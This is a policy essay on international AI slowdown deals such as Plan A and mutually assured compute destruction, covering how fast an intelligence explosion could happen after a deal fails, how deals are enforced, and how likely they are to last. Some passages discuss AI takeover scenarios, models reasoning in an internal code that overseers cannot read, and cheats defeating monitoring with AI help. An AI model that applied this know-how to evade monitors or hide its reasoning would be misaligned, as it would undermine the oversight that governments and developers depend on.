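Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so all three factors are guesses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses one near the middle. He assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the speed. His equations also correct the simple calculation, which slightly exaggerates how much the explosion shortens. A year-long explosion would benefit from chips delivered during that year, while a two-week explosion would get almost none. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a year-long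 explosion shortens to about 50 days in 2033 and five days in 2040, compared with 37 days and just under four without the correction.

A commenter on the Forethought essay objects that extra compute can't shorten everything. An experiment that takes a week to give a result takes a week however many chips researchers own. If 5% of a year-long explosion, or about 18 days, is this kind of waiting, the explosion would take 32 days in 2033 instead of 15, and 19 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. The objection is much stronger against the 2040 figure, which was already less believable. The factor of five may already allow for some waiting, but there is no good reason to expect the factor to stay the same while compute grows 10,000-fold.

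Kokotajlo accepts the basic mechanism. Rodriguez and Cox report that he told 80,000 Hours a race after a failed deal might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as it otherwise would, which is why Plan A includes mutually assured compute destruction. Even on the mildest assumptions in the table, a race that restarted in 2040 without that safeguard would be over in about three weeks, which may be too short for two governments to agree that it had begun.

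### Whether a faster race is more dangerous

A faster intelligence explosion is not necessarily more dangerous in Gan's model, which separates two kinds of risk. "State hazard" is the risk from having a powerful model in use, and it adds up month by month. "Step hazard" is the risk from training a more capable model with unknown properties, and it adds up with each gain in capability. Developers who move faster spend less time at each level of capability, so they face less state hazard.

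In Gan's scenario, AI progresses over 18 months from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers would resume with more chips and move faster through the most dangerous levels. A pause that started after about month 13 would raise the risk, because people would spend the year living with a more dangerous model.

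This conclusion is nearly the opposite of Davidson's. It assumes that a step up in capability is equally risky however quickly developers take it, and Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if that assumption is wrong. In his baseline, the two kinds of danger contribute equally. A race 25 times faster would remove nearly all the state hazard, so it would be more dangerous overall only if each step became about twice as risky.

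Davidson is probably right that a faster intelligence explosion would be more dangerous, though one that is 25 times as fast need not be anywhere near 25 times as dangerous. A faster explosion leaves less time for testing. If it takes ten generations of models, developers have about five weeks to test each generation in a year-long explosion, a day and a half in a two-week one, and 84 minutes in a 14-hour one. AI systems could run the tests faster too, but the people in charge would have to trust their results, and the race would be dangerous largely because nobody knew whether to trust those systems.

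### Forbidden methods, more racers and a closer race

Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. Every developer could therefore read about the banned methods, and a country that broke the deal could use them almost immediately. Suppose these methods together let each chip do the work of nine, which is two years of progress at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. If better algorithms speed up research as much as extra chips do, an explosion would be another 4.6 times faster, and one in 2033 would take three days instead of two weeks.

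Safety researchers would also understand the banned methods least, because nobody would have run them at full scale. If those methods included training models to reason in an internal code that people can't read, overseers would lose the ability to follow the models' reasoning just as the intelligence explosion began.

Forethought adds that more companies and countries would be able to start an explosion as the 2030s went on. If each project independently had a 2% chance of starting one in any given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be 4% with two projects, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. In reality, the projects wouldn't be independent, because one that feared a rival was about to start would be tempted to go first. But the plan spreads this ability on purpose to keep power from concentrating, and it can't easily do that without also raising the chance that someone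 starts an explosion.

The race between the United States and China would also be closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a leading country could halt alone before a rival six months behind overtook it. At the start of a mutual pause, the leader could halt for 12 months, because the rival makes most of its progress by copying the leader and would have less to copy as it caught up. After one year of the pause, the leader could halt for only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but the rival gains more chips with which to close it.

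If the rival has as much compute as the leader, the leader can stop for only 4.4 months at the start and 1.2 months after two years. Plan A would move China part of the way towards equal compute. A leader that could have stopped for a year before the deal to fix a safety problem might be able to stop for only a month or two after the deal failed.

Davidson worries particularly that China would win the race if the deal failed. The deal would have helped it catch up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and it already has an industrial advantage. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still believes Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. Someone who fears an American monopoly as much as a Chinese one might see the closer race as an improvement, though it would leave both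 countries less time for safety.

### What would outlast the deal

Safety research would be the most valuable thing left from a failed deal. Gan treats it as accumulated knowledge that keeps making later models safer. In his scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. He chose this rate to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much danger a year of safety research removes.

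Some of this knowledge would lose its value, because techniques developed for one kind of AI may not work on another, and after a failure developers would adopt the methods the deal had kept out of use. Developers racing each other would probably keep a test that takes ten minutes, or a training method that makes a model more honest at no extra cost. They would be much less likely to keep anything that made their models slower or weaker. A deal that produced quick and inexpensive safety methods would therefore have more lasting benefits than one whose safety came mostly from everyone agreeing to accept slower or weaker models.

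The plan would also use the years of the deal to improve how people make decisions. Astral Codex Ten describes a hope that AI forecasters and advisers would help voters and politicians see where each policy was likely to lead. Regulators would have gained experienced staff, and the public would have seen the results of experiments in which researchers deliberately create misaligned models under tight security to study their behavior. If those experiments went badly enough, they could help bring about a second deal. But voters who had just watched the first one collapse might conclude that deals with the other country don't work.

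After a deal failed, engineers would still have the monitoring tools and know how to check what a data centre is doing, which would save a second deal a year or two of preparation. Each government would also know where nearly all the other's chips were, which would help new inspectors but also anyone planning an attack.

### Early and late failure

A deal that collapsed in its first year would leave the world roughly where it started. Compute would have grown fivefold by the end of that year, and Plan A estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about four months. There would be little new safety research to offset this. One of Plan A's authors also warns that an early or badly run slowdown can use up the political support and the lead over rivals that a later attempt would need.

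A failure midway through the deal looks more dangerous than one near the start or end. By the start of 2034, compute would have grown about 630-fold, and an intelligence explosion would take four days. But Plan A does not reach expert-level AI until about 2035, and it relies on that AI to do most of the safety research. A failure in 2034 would therefore come after most of the speedup but before most of the safety research. Between then and 2040, an explosion would become only about seven times faster, while a huge number of AIs worked on alignment. If their research went well, each further year would probably make failure less harmful.

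*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of when to limit a new technology, supports the idea that the later a deal fails, the better. It suggests modelling safety work as a chance, in each period, that a dangerous technology becomes safe, with a smaller chance when people use the technology on a larger scale. If the chance is 20% a year, the technology has a 36% chance of becoming safe during a two-year deal and an 89% chance during a ten-year deal. A solution found during the deal would still exist after the deal ended, but developers in a race would have to choose to use it.

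Gan's results favour deals that fail late even more strongly. He models mutual pauses of different lengths, during which developers move their research compute into safety. If the two countries race from the start, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 27% with a one-year pause, 7% with two years and 2.3% with three, even though developers then resume with far more compute. The extra compute speeds up development, but this does little harm in the model because the danger of each step doesn't depend on speed.

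These figures also assume that the danger ends for both countries once one of them finishes, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%. Gan assumes that the second country makes only half as much progress on safety. The benefit of a long deal could therefore depend on whether both countries learn from the safety research done during it, which is an argument for publishing that research. The pauses in Gan's model also end on schedule. A deal that ended in accusations and threats would give developers less time to apply what they had learned.

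If alignment succeeded, most of the danger of a deal failing would eventually pass. In the scenario, around 2040, governments give final control over nuclear weapons and other dangerous powers to AI systems they are certain are aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is partly meant to stop people from wrecking the deal afterwards. If the governments were wrong, misaligned systems would control those powers.

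### Open collapse and slow loosening

If a government announces that it is leaving a slowdown deal, everyone finds out at the same time. Developers can turn all their chips to capability research within days and quickly use whatever potential for rapid progress built up during the slowdown. But other governments can also respond immediately, by tightening security, taking control of their own developers or offering new terms.

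When a deal is impaired, the same resources come into use gradually. One commenter on Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but it does no better on the standard tests. The Indian regulator has already approved it, and the American regulator has many other complaints to deal with. There is no crisis, and it's hard to say that anyone has done anything wrong. The AI Futures Project expects governments to handle disputes over safety rules case by case, which could allow many cases like this.

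Loosening a deal slowly is safer in one respect, because AI advances in smaller steps and people have some chance to notice problems. But it becomes much less safe as compute accumulates. In 2033, 1% of the world's compute would equal all the compute the world had in 2030. Letting developers use just 1% of their chips for unrestricted research would then be enough for an intelligence explosion at the original speed, and by 2040, 0.01% would be enough.

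People would also keep relying on limits that no longer worked. For instance, safety researchers would prepare for the models the deal allowed, even though someone might already have a much more capable one.

Impairment is therefore milder than an open collapse if inspectors notice it within a year or so. If nobody notices, the race would still be slower than after an open collapse, but the outcome could be worse because governments would not know they were racing.

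### How dangerous the race would have been anyway

The strength of Davidson's argument depends heavily on what one expects from AI. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, he says, making it 100 times faster can't make matters much worse. But if AI would otherwise have developed without an explosion, with a 10% risk of extinction, a failed deal could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

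The danger added by a failed deal can be measured by how many times people would have to survive the original race to face the same risk. If a failed deal doubles the danger, the risk is the same as going through that race twice. For example, if the original race has a 75% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving it once is 25% and the chance of surviving it twice is 0.25² ≈ 6%, so the failed deal raises the risk from 75% to about 94%.

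| Risk with no deal | After a failure that halves the danger | After one that doubles it | After one that multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 29% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 13% | 44% | 94% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 65% |

A failed deal would halve the hazard rate, which is the risk of disaster at any given moment, if the safety research it left behind mattered more than the extra speed. For someone who starts with a 99% overall chance of disaster, that chance falls by nine percentage points if the rate halves and rises by only one if it doubles. For someone who starts at 10%, it falls by five points if the rate halves and rises by nine if it doubles. Two people could therefore agree on exactly how a failed deal would affect AI development and still disagree about whether to risk one.

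Most of the people involved consider an AI takeover neither nearly certain nor very unlikely. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and Lifland puts the chance of a takeover at 75% in a race at nearly full speed. At these levels, the added danger from a failed deal matters more than it would to someone who already put the chance at 99%. If a failure doubled the danger, so that people in effect faced Lifland's 75% risk twice, the chance of avoiding a takeover would fall from 25% to about 6%.

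The default risk also affects how governments behave before a deal fails, and a deal can be fragile whether that risk is high or low. Gan finds that if a race is as dangerous as in his main scenario, the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart it is therefore empty until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. With a default risk of 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but the deal is worth so little that the countries almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring. The exact dates depend on monitoring costs that Gan made up for the example.

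In Davidson's optimistic case, a deal could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. He attributes this to compute bottlenecks. If AI systems think of new algorithms faster than the available chips can test them, the supply of chips limits progress, and better AI researchers don't speed it up very much. A deal that holds back algorithms while chips accumulate removes this bottleneck, so the AI systems can test their ideas all at once when the deal fails.

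One reply is that chips would accumulate even without a deal. A second commenter on the Forethought essay doesn't think an intelligence explosion is approaching, because today's models take too long to learn deep new skills. But the commenter thinks the models' success is funding a dangerous build-up of compute, which someone could use to set off an explosion unpredictably, with or without a deal. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years, compared with 100-fold in Plan A.

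This reply only partly answers Davidson's point. Without a deal, developers would use new chips as they arrived, and new algorithms and safety problems would appear gradually alongside them. With a deal, whoever broke it would have three years or more of unused progress to draw on. Recent evidence also makes the optimistic case less likely, since METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. If that continues to hold, the race that a deal postpones would have been dangerous anyway, and a failed deal could make it worse.

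## Provisions meant to make failure rarer or less harmful

Negotiators can try to make a slowdown deal less likely to fail, or to limit the damage when it does. Plan A relies heavily on limiting the damage, since it would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Other proposals call for building fewer data centres, or for ordinary treaty provisions such as notice periods and graded penalties.

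### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under MACD, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the Americans racing, it could stop the messages and send troops over the border to seize the data centres. The United States could do the same in Canada. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that either method might be enough alone, but he recommends both because some politicians will distrust a technical switch that somebody might hack, and others will refuse to put data centres in Mongolia.

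The foreign sites would keep a fight over chips away from cities. Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Northern Virginia could start a world war, but Chinese troops seizing remote buildings in Mongolia might not. The American operators would probably wreck their own chips before the troops arrived. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said Plan A could work without MACD but would be riskier. If a deal broke down over Taiwan, for example, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway.

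Each country would also keep a reserve of chips that the other could not reach. Each reserve would match what that country had before the deal, so a collapse would return both countries to roughly the old balance. The shares below come from Davidson's essay for Forethought. The last column assumes that the reserve equals all the world's compute in 2030 and the total grows 10,000-fold by 2040.

| | Share of world compute in 2040 | Share of the reserve | What it keeps after MACD |
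|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | About 1/4,400 of its compute |
| China | 20% | 8% | 1/25,000 |
| Everyone else | 45% | 12% | 1/37,500 |

MACD would leave so little compute that an intelligence explosion would take about as long as it would have in 2030. But developers would have newer algorithms than in 2030 to run on the old chips, and engineers would still know how to make better chips.

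### Catching and stopping a race in time

In Davidson's account, a competent cheat would compromise the monitoring equipment and start an intelligence explosion in secret, copying its new models and algorithms to a safe place as it went. It would also prepare to defend its data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone noticed. It might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for gaps in the monitoring. Davidson suggests building AI systems everywhere to refuse this kind of work, but admits this is tricky because engineers who want to strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same gaps.

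Kokotajlo relies on Plan A's public research logs, which rival companies and foreign governments could read as the work happened. This safeguard should work against a company that openly breaks the rules, but not against a state that has falsified the logs.

The governments might have more time than Davidson fears. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he would guess that ten times the compute gives a speed-up of about three times, while Davidson uses five times. On Kokotajlo's guess, a race in 2033 would last about six weeks, and two governments could plausibly discover it and respond. But a race in 2040 would still last less than a week, leaving them almost no time to check whether the evidence was real.

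The response to cheating would also have to be quick, because a cheat could disable the off-switches beforehand, disrupt the other side's military operations and fly in troops to hold the data centres. As a precaution, Davidson would ban each country from keeping forces near the country that hosts its data centres. Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, because a country with working chip factories and billions of robots could soon build more. Plan A would put the factories and robots within the rival's reach as well, in special economic zones. By then, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

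### Whether a government would go through with it

Davidson worries most that fear of retaliation would protect a country that breaks the deal. The name MACD recalls mutually assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power attacks another because it would be destroyed in return. The same logic would deter the victim of a breach from attacking the cheat's data centres, because the cheat would then destroy the victim's.

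A simple calculation gives an idea of how frightened a government would have to be. Let *c* be the share of everything it values that it would lose by triggering MACD. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if it lets the cheat carry on, and *q*′ the chance that remains if it triggers MACD, since the cheat may have saved its models and algorithms. The government does better by triggering MACD if

(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*′) > 1 − *q*.

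Suppose *q*′ is 20%. If the government would lose 10% of what it values through MACD, it should act once it puts *q* above 28%. The threshold rises to 44% for a 30% loss and 60% for a 50% loss. The economy would depend more on AI every year, making the threat harder to carry out, while the accumulated compute would make it more necessary.

Kokotajlo accepts that using MACD would cause huge losses and thinks it should. If governments could destroy each other's data centres without losing much themselves, they might threaten to do so over a tariff. He wants them to use MACD only to stop something even worse, and to settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

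Kokotajlo also described to 80,000 Hours how the threat might fail. After several good years, a new American president favours faster AI, and companies present what looks like a sound argument that they can reach superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but don't want to wreck the economy over a danger they think probably won't materialise, so the United States goes ahead. He considers even this much better than the present race, because people would have had years to examine the safety argument.

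That seems right if the remaining risk is low. But governments would have to estimate it from disputed evidence, perhaps within days. At a cost of 30%, a government should trigger MACD if it thinks the risk is 50%, but not if it thinks the risk is 15%. Experts who have read the same research could easily disagree by that much. Kokotajlo says his main concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and MACD does not address a danger they have failed to recognise.

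The reserve also means that MACD would probably deter China more than the United States. China would have more than half as much compute as the United States before MACD and a tenth as much afterwards. This gives China an extra reason not to punish an American breach, whereas the United States would increase its lead by punishing a Chinese one. An equal reserve would fix this, but the United States would permanently give up its original advantage.

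### Using it for the wrong reason

A government might also trigger MACD when nobody has cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that the reasons could have nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for instance, Beijing might gain by destroying everyone's chips. An unstable American president might trigger MACD on impulse. Before signing, each government would have to weigh a definite new threat from its main rival against a vague one from AI. The split of the reserve also gives Washington a reason to trigger MACD, since the United States would then have ten times as much compute as China.

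Friedman compares the data centres unfavourably with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, because the data centres create pressure to use them or lose them. A country with missiles on submarines can wait out a doubtful warning because it could still retaliate. The reserve helps a little, since each side would keep something, but by 2040 this would be a tiny fraction of what it stood to lose.

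Davidson's remedy for hesitation would make false alarms more dangerous. He suggests that, as compute accumulates, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. If each side had such a system, and each system gave a false alarm once in 10,000 days on average, the chance of at least one false alarm during a ten-year deal would be about 52%, assuming the alarms were independent. The systems would have to be far more reliable than that to be safer than leaving the decision to a president who might hesitate, and nobody could test them on a real breach.

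Withholding the coded messages for a day or two would be a better first response. The owner would lose some working time but keep the chips, and the messages could resume if the alarm was false. A government would be much more willing to do this than to destroy a large part of two economies. The pause would fail if the cheating party had disabled the mechanism, but chips that kept running without the messages would be good evidence of cheating.

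### Sabotage without an agreement

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, would use a similar threat without a deal. States would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Supporters expect states to do this anyway. They want governments to prepare for it and to state in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, so that countries can develop AI only on terms their rivals will tolerate.

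MAIM has two advantages over MACD. It doesn't need anyone's consent, so it could still work after a deal had collapsed. And an attacker wouldn't necessarily lose its own data centres, especially if the victim couldn't tell who had caused the damage, so governments might be more willing to act. But without inspectors, they would have to guess from intelligence whether a rival's large training run was a bid for dominance, and a wrong guess could mean a missile strike on another country's territory. MACD is partly an attempt to make such attacks less bloody by agreeing on the targets beforehand.

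### Limiting compute instead of algorithms

Most of these difficulties come from the huge amount of compute that Plan A allows countries to build. Davidson proposes instead that governments ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same chips could do about 3.4 times as much after three years, whereas under Plan A the world would have 100 times as many chips. Developers who broke the deal could start building data centres again, but this would take time and other governments could see them doing it.

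A provision that kept anyone from being able to reach superintelligence in a week would make a failed deal less harmful. It might also make failure rarer, because a government would have less reason to cheat or to fear that its rival will. It would not stop a deal from failing because a new president was hostile to it or public fear faded.

The main drawback is that developers might have to use less safe kinds of AI. With few chips, they would have to rely on smaller, more efficient models, which might reason in an internal code that people can't read. They would also find it harder to accept a "safety tax", the loss of efficiency that comes with a safer method. Kokotajlo gives the example of a method that makes AI ten times less efficient. If compute is growing quickly, developers can make up for this within a year or two, but if it isn't, they have a tenth as much useful AI. He also suspects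 that new designs cause more alignment problems than larger versions of familiar ones, because they can break the methods researchers use to keep AI under control.

Algorithms also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson suggests tighter security and favouring algorithms that work well only at very large scale. Engineers could also design the best software and chips for each other, so that the software would run badly on other hardware. These measures would work much better if the algorithms stayed secret, but Plan A publishes them. A deal that limited compute would therefore probably have to give up some of Plan A's openness, and with it some of the outside scrutiny of dangerous research.

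The two men also disagree about which choice is easier to undo. Kokotajlo says that you can destroy data centres but can't uninvent an algorithm. Davidson replies that people will be very reluctant to destroy such expensive data centres. If governments limit compute first and the new kinds of AI prove too hard to align, they can allow more chips, though these will take a while to build. But if they allow the chips first and MACD doesn't work, they will have to persuade owners to give up their chips. Davidson would limit compute at first, giving governments time to learn whether they can stop covert projects and make MACD reliable.

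Davidson's argument is stronger, because Kokotajlo's kind of reversibility depends on somebody actually destroying the data centres, which is the most doubtful part of his plan. Neither is confident about the overall choice, though. Davidson says he isn't sure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres.

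The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts training compute and research but would leave existing chips and chip factories in place. They acknowledge that this leaves a short "breakout time", the period a country would need to build superintelligence after openly abandoning the treaty. If governments dismantled the chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others could intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve safe uses of AI, and rely instead on inspectors and a firm response.

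### Making it harder to leave

Limits written into domestic law would protect a deal against a change of government better than a president's promise, because repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress. A statute that limited AI developers directly would also remain in force after the president withdrew from the treaty it implemented. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home before seeking a deal with China. He suggests explicitly giving the government power to stop an intelligence explosion, with the Supreme Court or a congressional committee overseeing the president's use of that power.

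Congress could also try to stop a president from withdrawing from a deal without its approval. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether such a law would hold up in court, since the Supreme Court declined in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) to decide whether a president may end a treaty without Congress. Even if the law held up, a president could stay in a slowdown deal and stop enforcing it. A similar Chinese law would reassure the United States even less, because the Communist Party can change or ignore it.

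Notice periods give other governments time to persuade a country to stay in an agreement. In 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, one day before it would have taken effect. When it resumed its withdrawal in 2003, it said it had to wait only the one remaining day. A slowdown deal should therefore require a full notice period after each new notice.

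An agreement that allows withdrawal on six months' notice should keep the limits and inspections in force until the notice runs out, and require the departing country to shut down its new data centres before then. Otherwise, that country could use the six months to prepare for a race. These terms would let a government leave for reasons other than racing, such as a trade dispute, without setting off an immediate race. They would not stop a government that meant to race in secret, since it would never give notice.

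The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting its limits include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. Having no fixed end date avoids a forced renegotiation at a bad moment, like the one over New START. But somebody would have to decide whether the conditions had been met, and experts might never agree. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to choose between waiting while a covert project catches up and ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

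### Penalties short of destruction

Very large penalties are poor deterrents to small breaches because governments are unlikely to impose them. Suppose a country gains 2 units by hiding some chips. If other governments have a 0.1% chance of imposing a 1,000-unit penalty, the country's expected loss is 1 unit, so it cheats. If they have an 80% chance of imposing a 5-unit penalty, its expected loss is 4 units, so it complies. MACD is like the 1,000-unit penalty, because nobody would destroy a large part of the world economy over 20,000 missing chips.

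Scher and colleagues propose responses that escalate from diplomacy and economic sanctions to disrupting a dangerous AI project. These would work best against smaller countries that stayed outside the treaty, because the United States and China could punish them together. They would work less well between the United States and China, because the accused country could block any joint punishment if the two-member Executive Council needed both votes.

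The Iran nuclear agreement got around a similar veto by making the return of sanctions the default. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not block the sanctions, because a complaining country with a veto could defeat any resolution to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. The procedure punished Iran's breach but did not prevent it, since Iran had by then been enriching uranium far beyond the limits for years.

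A slowdown deal could set an automatic penalty for unexplained anomalies. If inspectors reported missing chips and the host didn't account for them within 30 days, its allowance of new compute would fall by, say, ten times the number missing. Neither government would have to make a difficult decision about whether to respond, so a breach would be less likely to go unanswered. But a government could invent anomalies to hold its rival back, so the penalty would have to be small enough to tolerate and easy to reverse, and a neutral party would have to establish the facts.

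Friedman asks for third-party dispute resolution, which Plan A lacks. Kokotajlo has suggested that auditors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland might work in the research data centres alongside American and Chinese ones. These auditors could credibly report how many chips were missing or whether somebody had tampered with a monitoring device. They would have a much harder time ruling that a new training method was too dangerous, because neither superpower is likely to let a third country decide that. A large country can also disable a tribunal it dislikes. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

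### Limits that change on schedule

Scher and colleagues would keep the Executive Council small so that updating the training thresholds requires few countries to agree, but a government that benefits from a loose limit could still refuse. An automatic schedule would remove the advantage of refusing, because the limit would tighten every year at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress unless both governments agreed to leave it unchanged.

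An automatic schedule would soon become hard to enforce if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. The draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to one after two and a half years, and then to hardware that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit would take almost seven years to reach one H100. Scheduled revision can therefore keep a compute limit useful for several years, but it can't replace limits on research.

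Plan A's capability ceiling needs no such schedule because it stays the same when the two governments disagree. But after a few years of deadlock, a government that badly wanted a higher ceiling might leave the agreement.

### Giving everyone something to lose

A deal that makes its members rich should be harder to abandon, especially once people have stopped fearing AI. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions on countries that still refuse. Generous terms would mainly help win over countries that might otherwise host developers trying to escape the limits.

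The gains could also upset the balance between the two main parties, the United States and China. If their economies started out equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A proposes that countries limit their growth to one doubling a year and enforce the cap with tradable limits on compute. This would address the fear of falling behind that makes rivals abandon agreements, but both governments would have to hold back growth that their citizens could see was possible. The cap would be hard to enforce in a democracy, and perhaps only slightly easier in China.

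Davidson would like the plan to keep the present balance of AI power between the two countries, which would reassure Washington but give Beijing much less reason to sign. Shared wealth gives governments more to lose by leaving a deal, but it conflicts with MACD because it also gives them more to lose by punishing a country that cheats.

### Starting small

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back. If one failed, the two countries would lose little, and each would have learned something about how the other behaves under an agreement. Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They note that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments can take the first steps now, without the political will for a full ban.

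They also give strong reasons not to stay at the early stages for long. Each year of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to find, and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors also have to control how people use AI, which is far more intrusive. Early steps such as hotlines and shared tests don't limit any of this. Negotiators could partly guard against these risks by agreeing at the outset what would trigger the next stage, such as an AI system that could do most AI research unaided.

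MACD would benefit from an early trial, because losing the new data centres would hurt much less a year into Plan A than in 2040. The United States and China could each switch off one of the other's data centres for a day, with warning, to see whether the coded messages worked and how long the chips took to stop. A successful drill wouldn't prove that either government would use MACD in a crisis, but if the drill failed, the governments would know not to build the next hundred data centres.

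## The odds of decline and the choice between plans

Better provisions can lower the risk that a slowdown deal weakens or ends, but nobody expects them to remove it. The size of the remaining risk affects whether a deal is worth making, and whether governments should use the time it gives them to keep developing AI cautiously, as in Plan A, or should stop development for decades, as in the stronger versions of Plan S.

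### How likely decline is

Eli Lifland puts the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes highly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, split about equally between the two outcomes. The AI Futures Project's figure for ten years is about 48%, which another Plan A author rounds to 50%. These figures assume that governments have already made a deal, so they exclude the much larger chance that there is never one.

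The middle of Lifland's range gives a deal a 62.5% chance of lasting five years. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of getting through any one year is 0.625^(1/5) ≈ 0.91, so the yearly risk is about 9%. With a 52% chance of lasting ten years, a deal that has already lasted five has a 0.52/0.625 ≈ 83% chance of lasting another five, so the yearly risk over that second period is a little under 4%.

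| Years of the deal | Chance of decline by the end | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 35–40% | About 9% |
| 6–10 | About 48% | About 4% |

More than three quarters of the ten-year risk therefore comes in the first five years. One possible reason is that a deal becomes sturdier as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to it. Another is that weak deals fail first. Suppose half of all deals are fragile, with a 20% yearly risk, and half are sturdy, with a 1% risk, and nobody can tell which kind they have signed. Then 36% would decline within five years and 49% within ten. These results are very close to the published figures, even though no individual deal became safer.

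The two explanations lead to very different forecasts over longer periods. If every deal faces a yearly risk of just under 4% from the sixth year on, each has about a 12% chance of lasting 50 years. In the example with fragile and sturdy deals, the chance is 30%. The published ten-year figures fit both explanations, so they are a poor guide to a shutdown meant to last for decades.

The arms-control record fits Lifland's estimates fairly well. Of the seven well-known agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Iran deal, two (29%) ran into serious trouble within five years and three (43%) within ten. But two more did so in their eleventh year, and counting them would raise the share to 71%. The risk also showed no sign of falling with age, since half of the four agreements that got through ten years were in trouble by the fifteenth. With only seven cases, one or two dates near a cutoff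 can change the result greatly.

Kokotajlo's group also has evidence from about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to do something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the others, but roughly two ended badly in a similar way. In one, the players restricted compute without publishing the research and made little progress on alignment in several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over during the rush to superintelligence.

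Two failures in ten games would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, even in a fair sample of possible futures. These games were not a fair sample, because the players were mostly guessing how a president or a chief executive would behave. The games are more useful as a reminder that the risk is probably uneven over time. A deal signed in 2029 would face a possible change of president in January 2033 and another in January 2037, and those two months could easily be riskier for the deal than the years between them.

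Lifland says his estimate has high error bars. In its follow-up post *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project asks other researchers to look into the base rates "more seriously" and to think about how Plan A differs from past agreements, partly because it is a much bigger deal. It isn't obvious whether that difference makes the deal more or less likely to last, since governments would have more reason both to keep it and to break it. People may also disagree about when a weakened deal counts as highly impaired, an outcome that accounts for half of the estimate. A ten-year risk of 30% or 70% would be hard to rule out.

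### When a fragile deal is better than none

A deal with a 48% chance of failing may still be a good idea. It depends on how dangerous the world would be without one and on what happens after a failure. One of Plan A's authors has published his own rough chances of a great future under three policies:

- 95% for a well-run ten-year Plan A
- 50% for a crude ten-year slowdown that caps compute harshly and makes no exception for safety research
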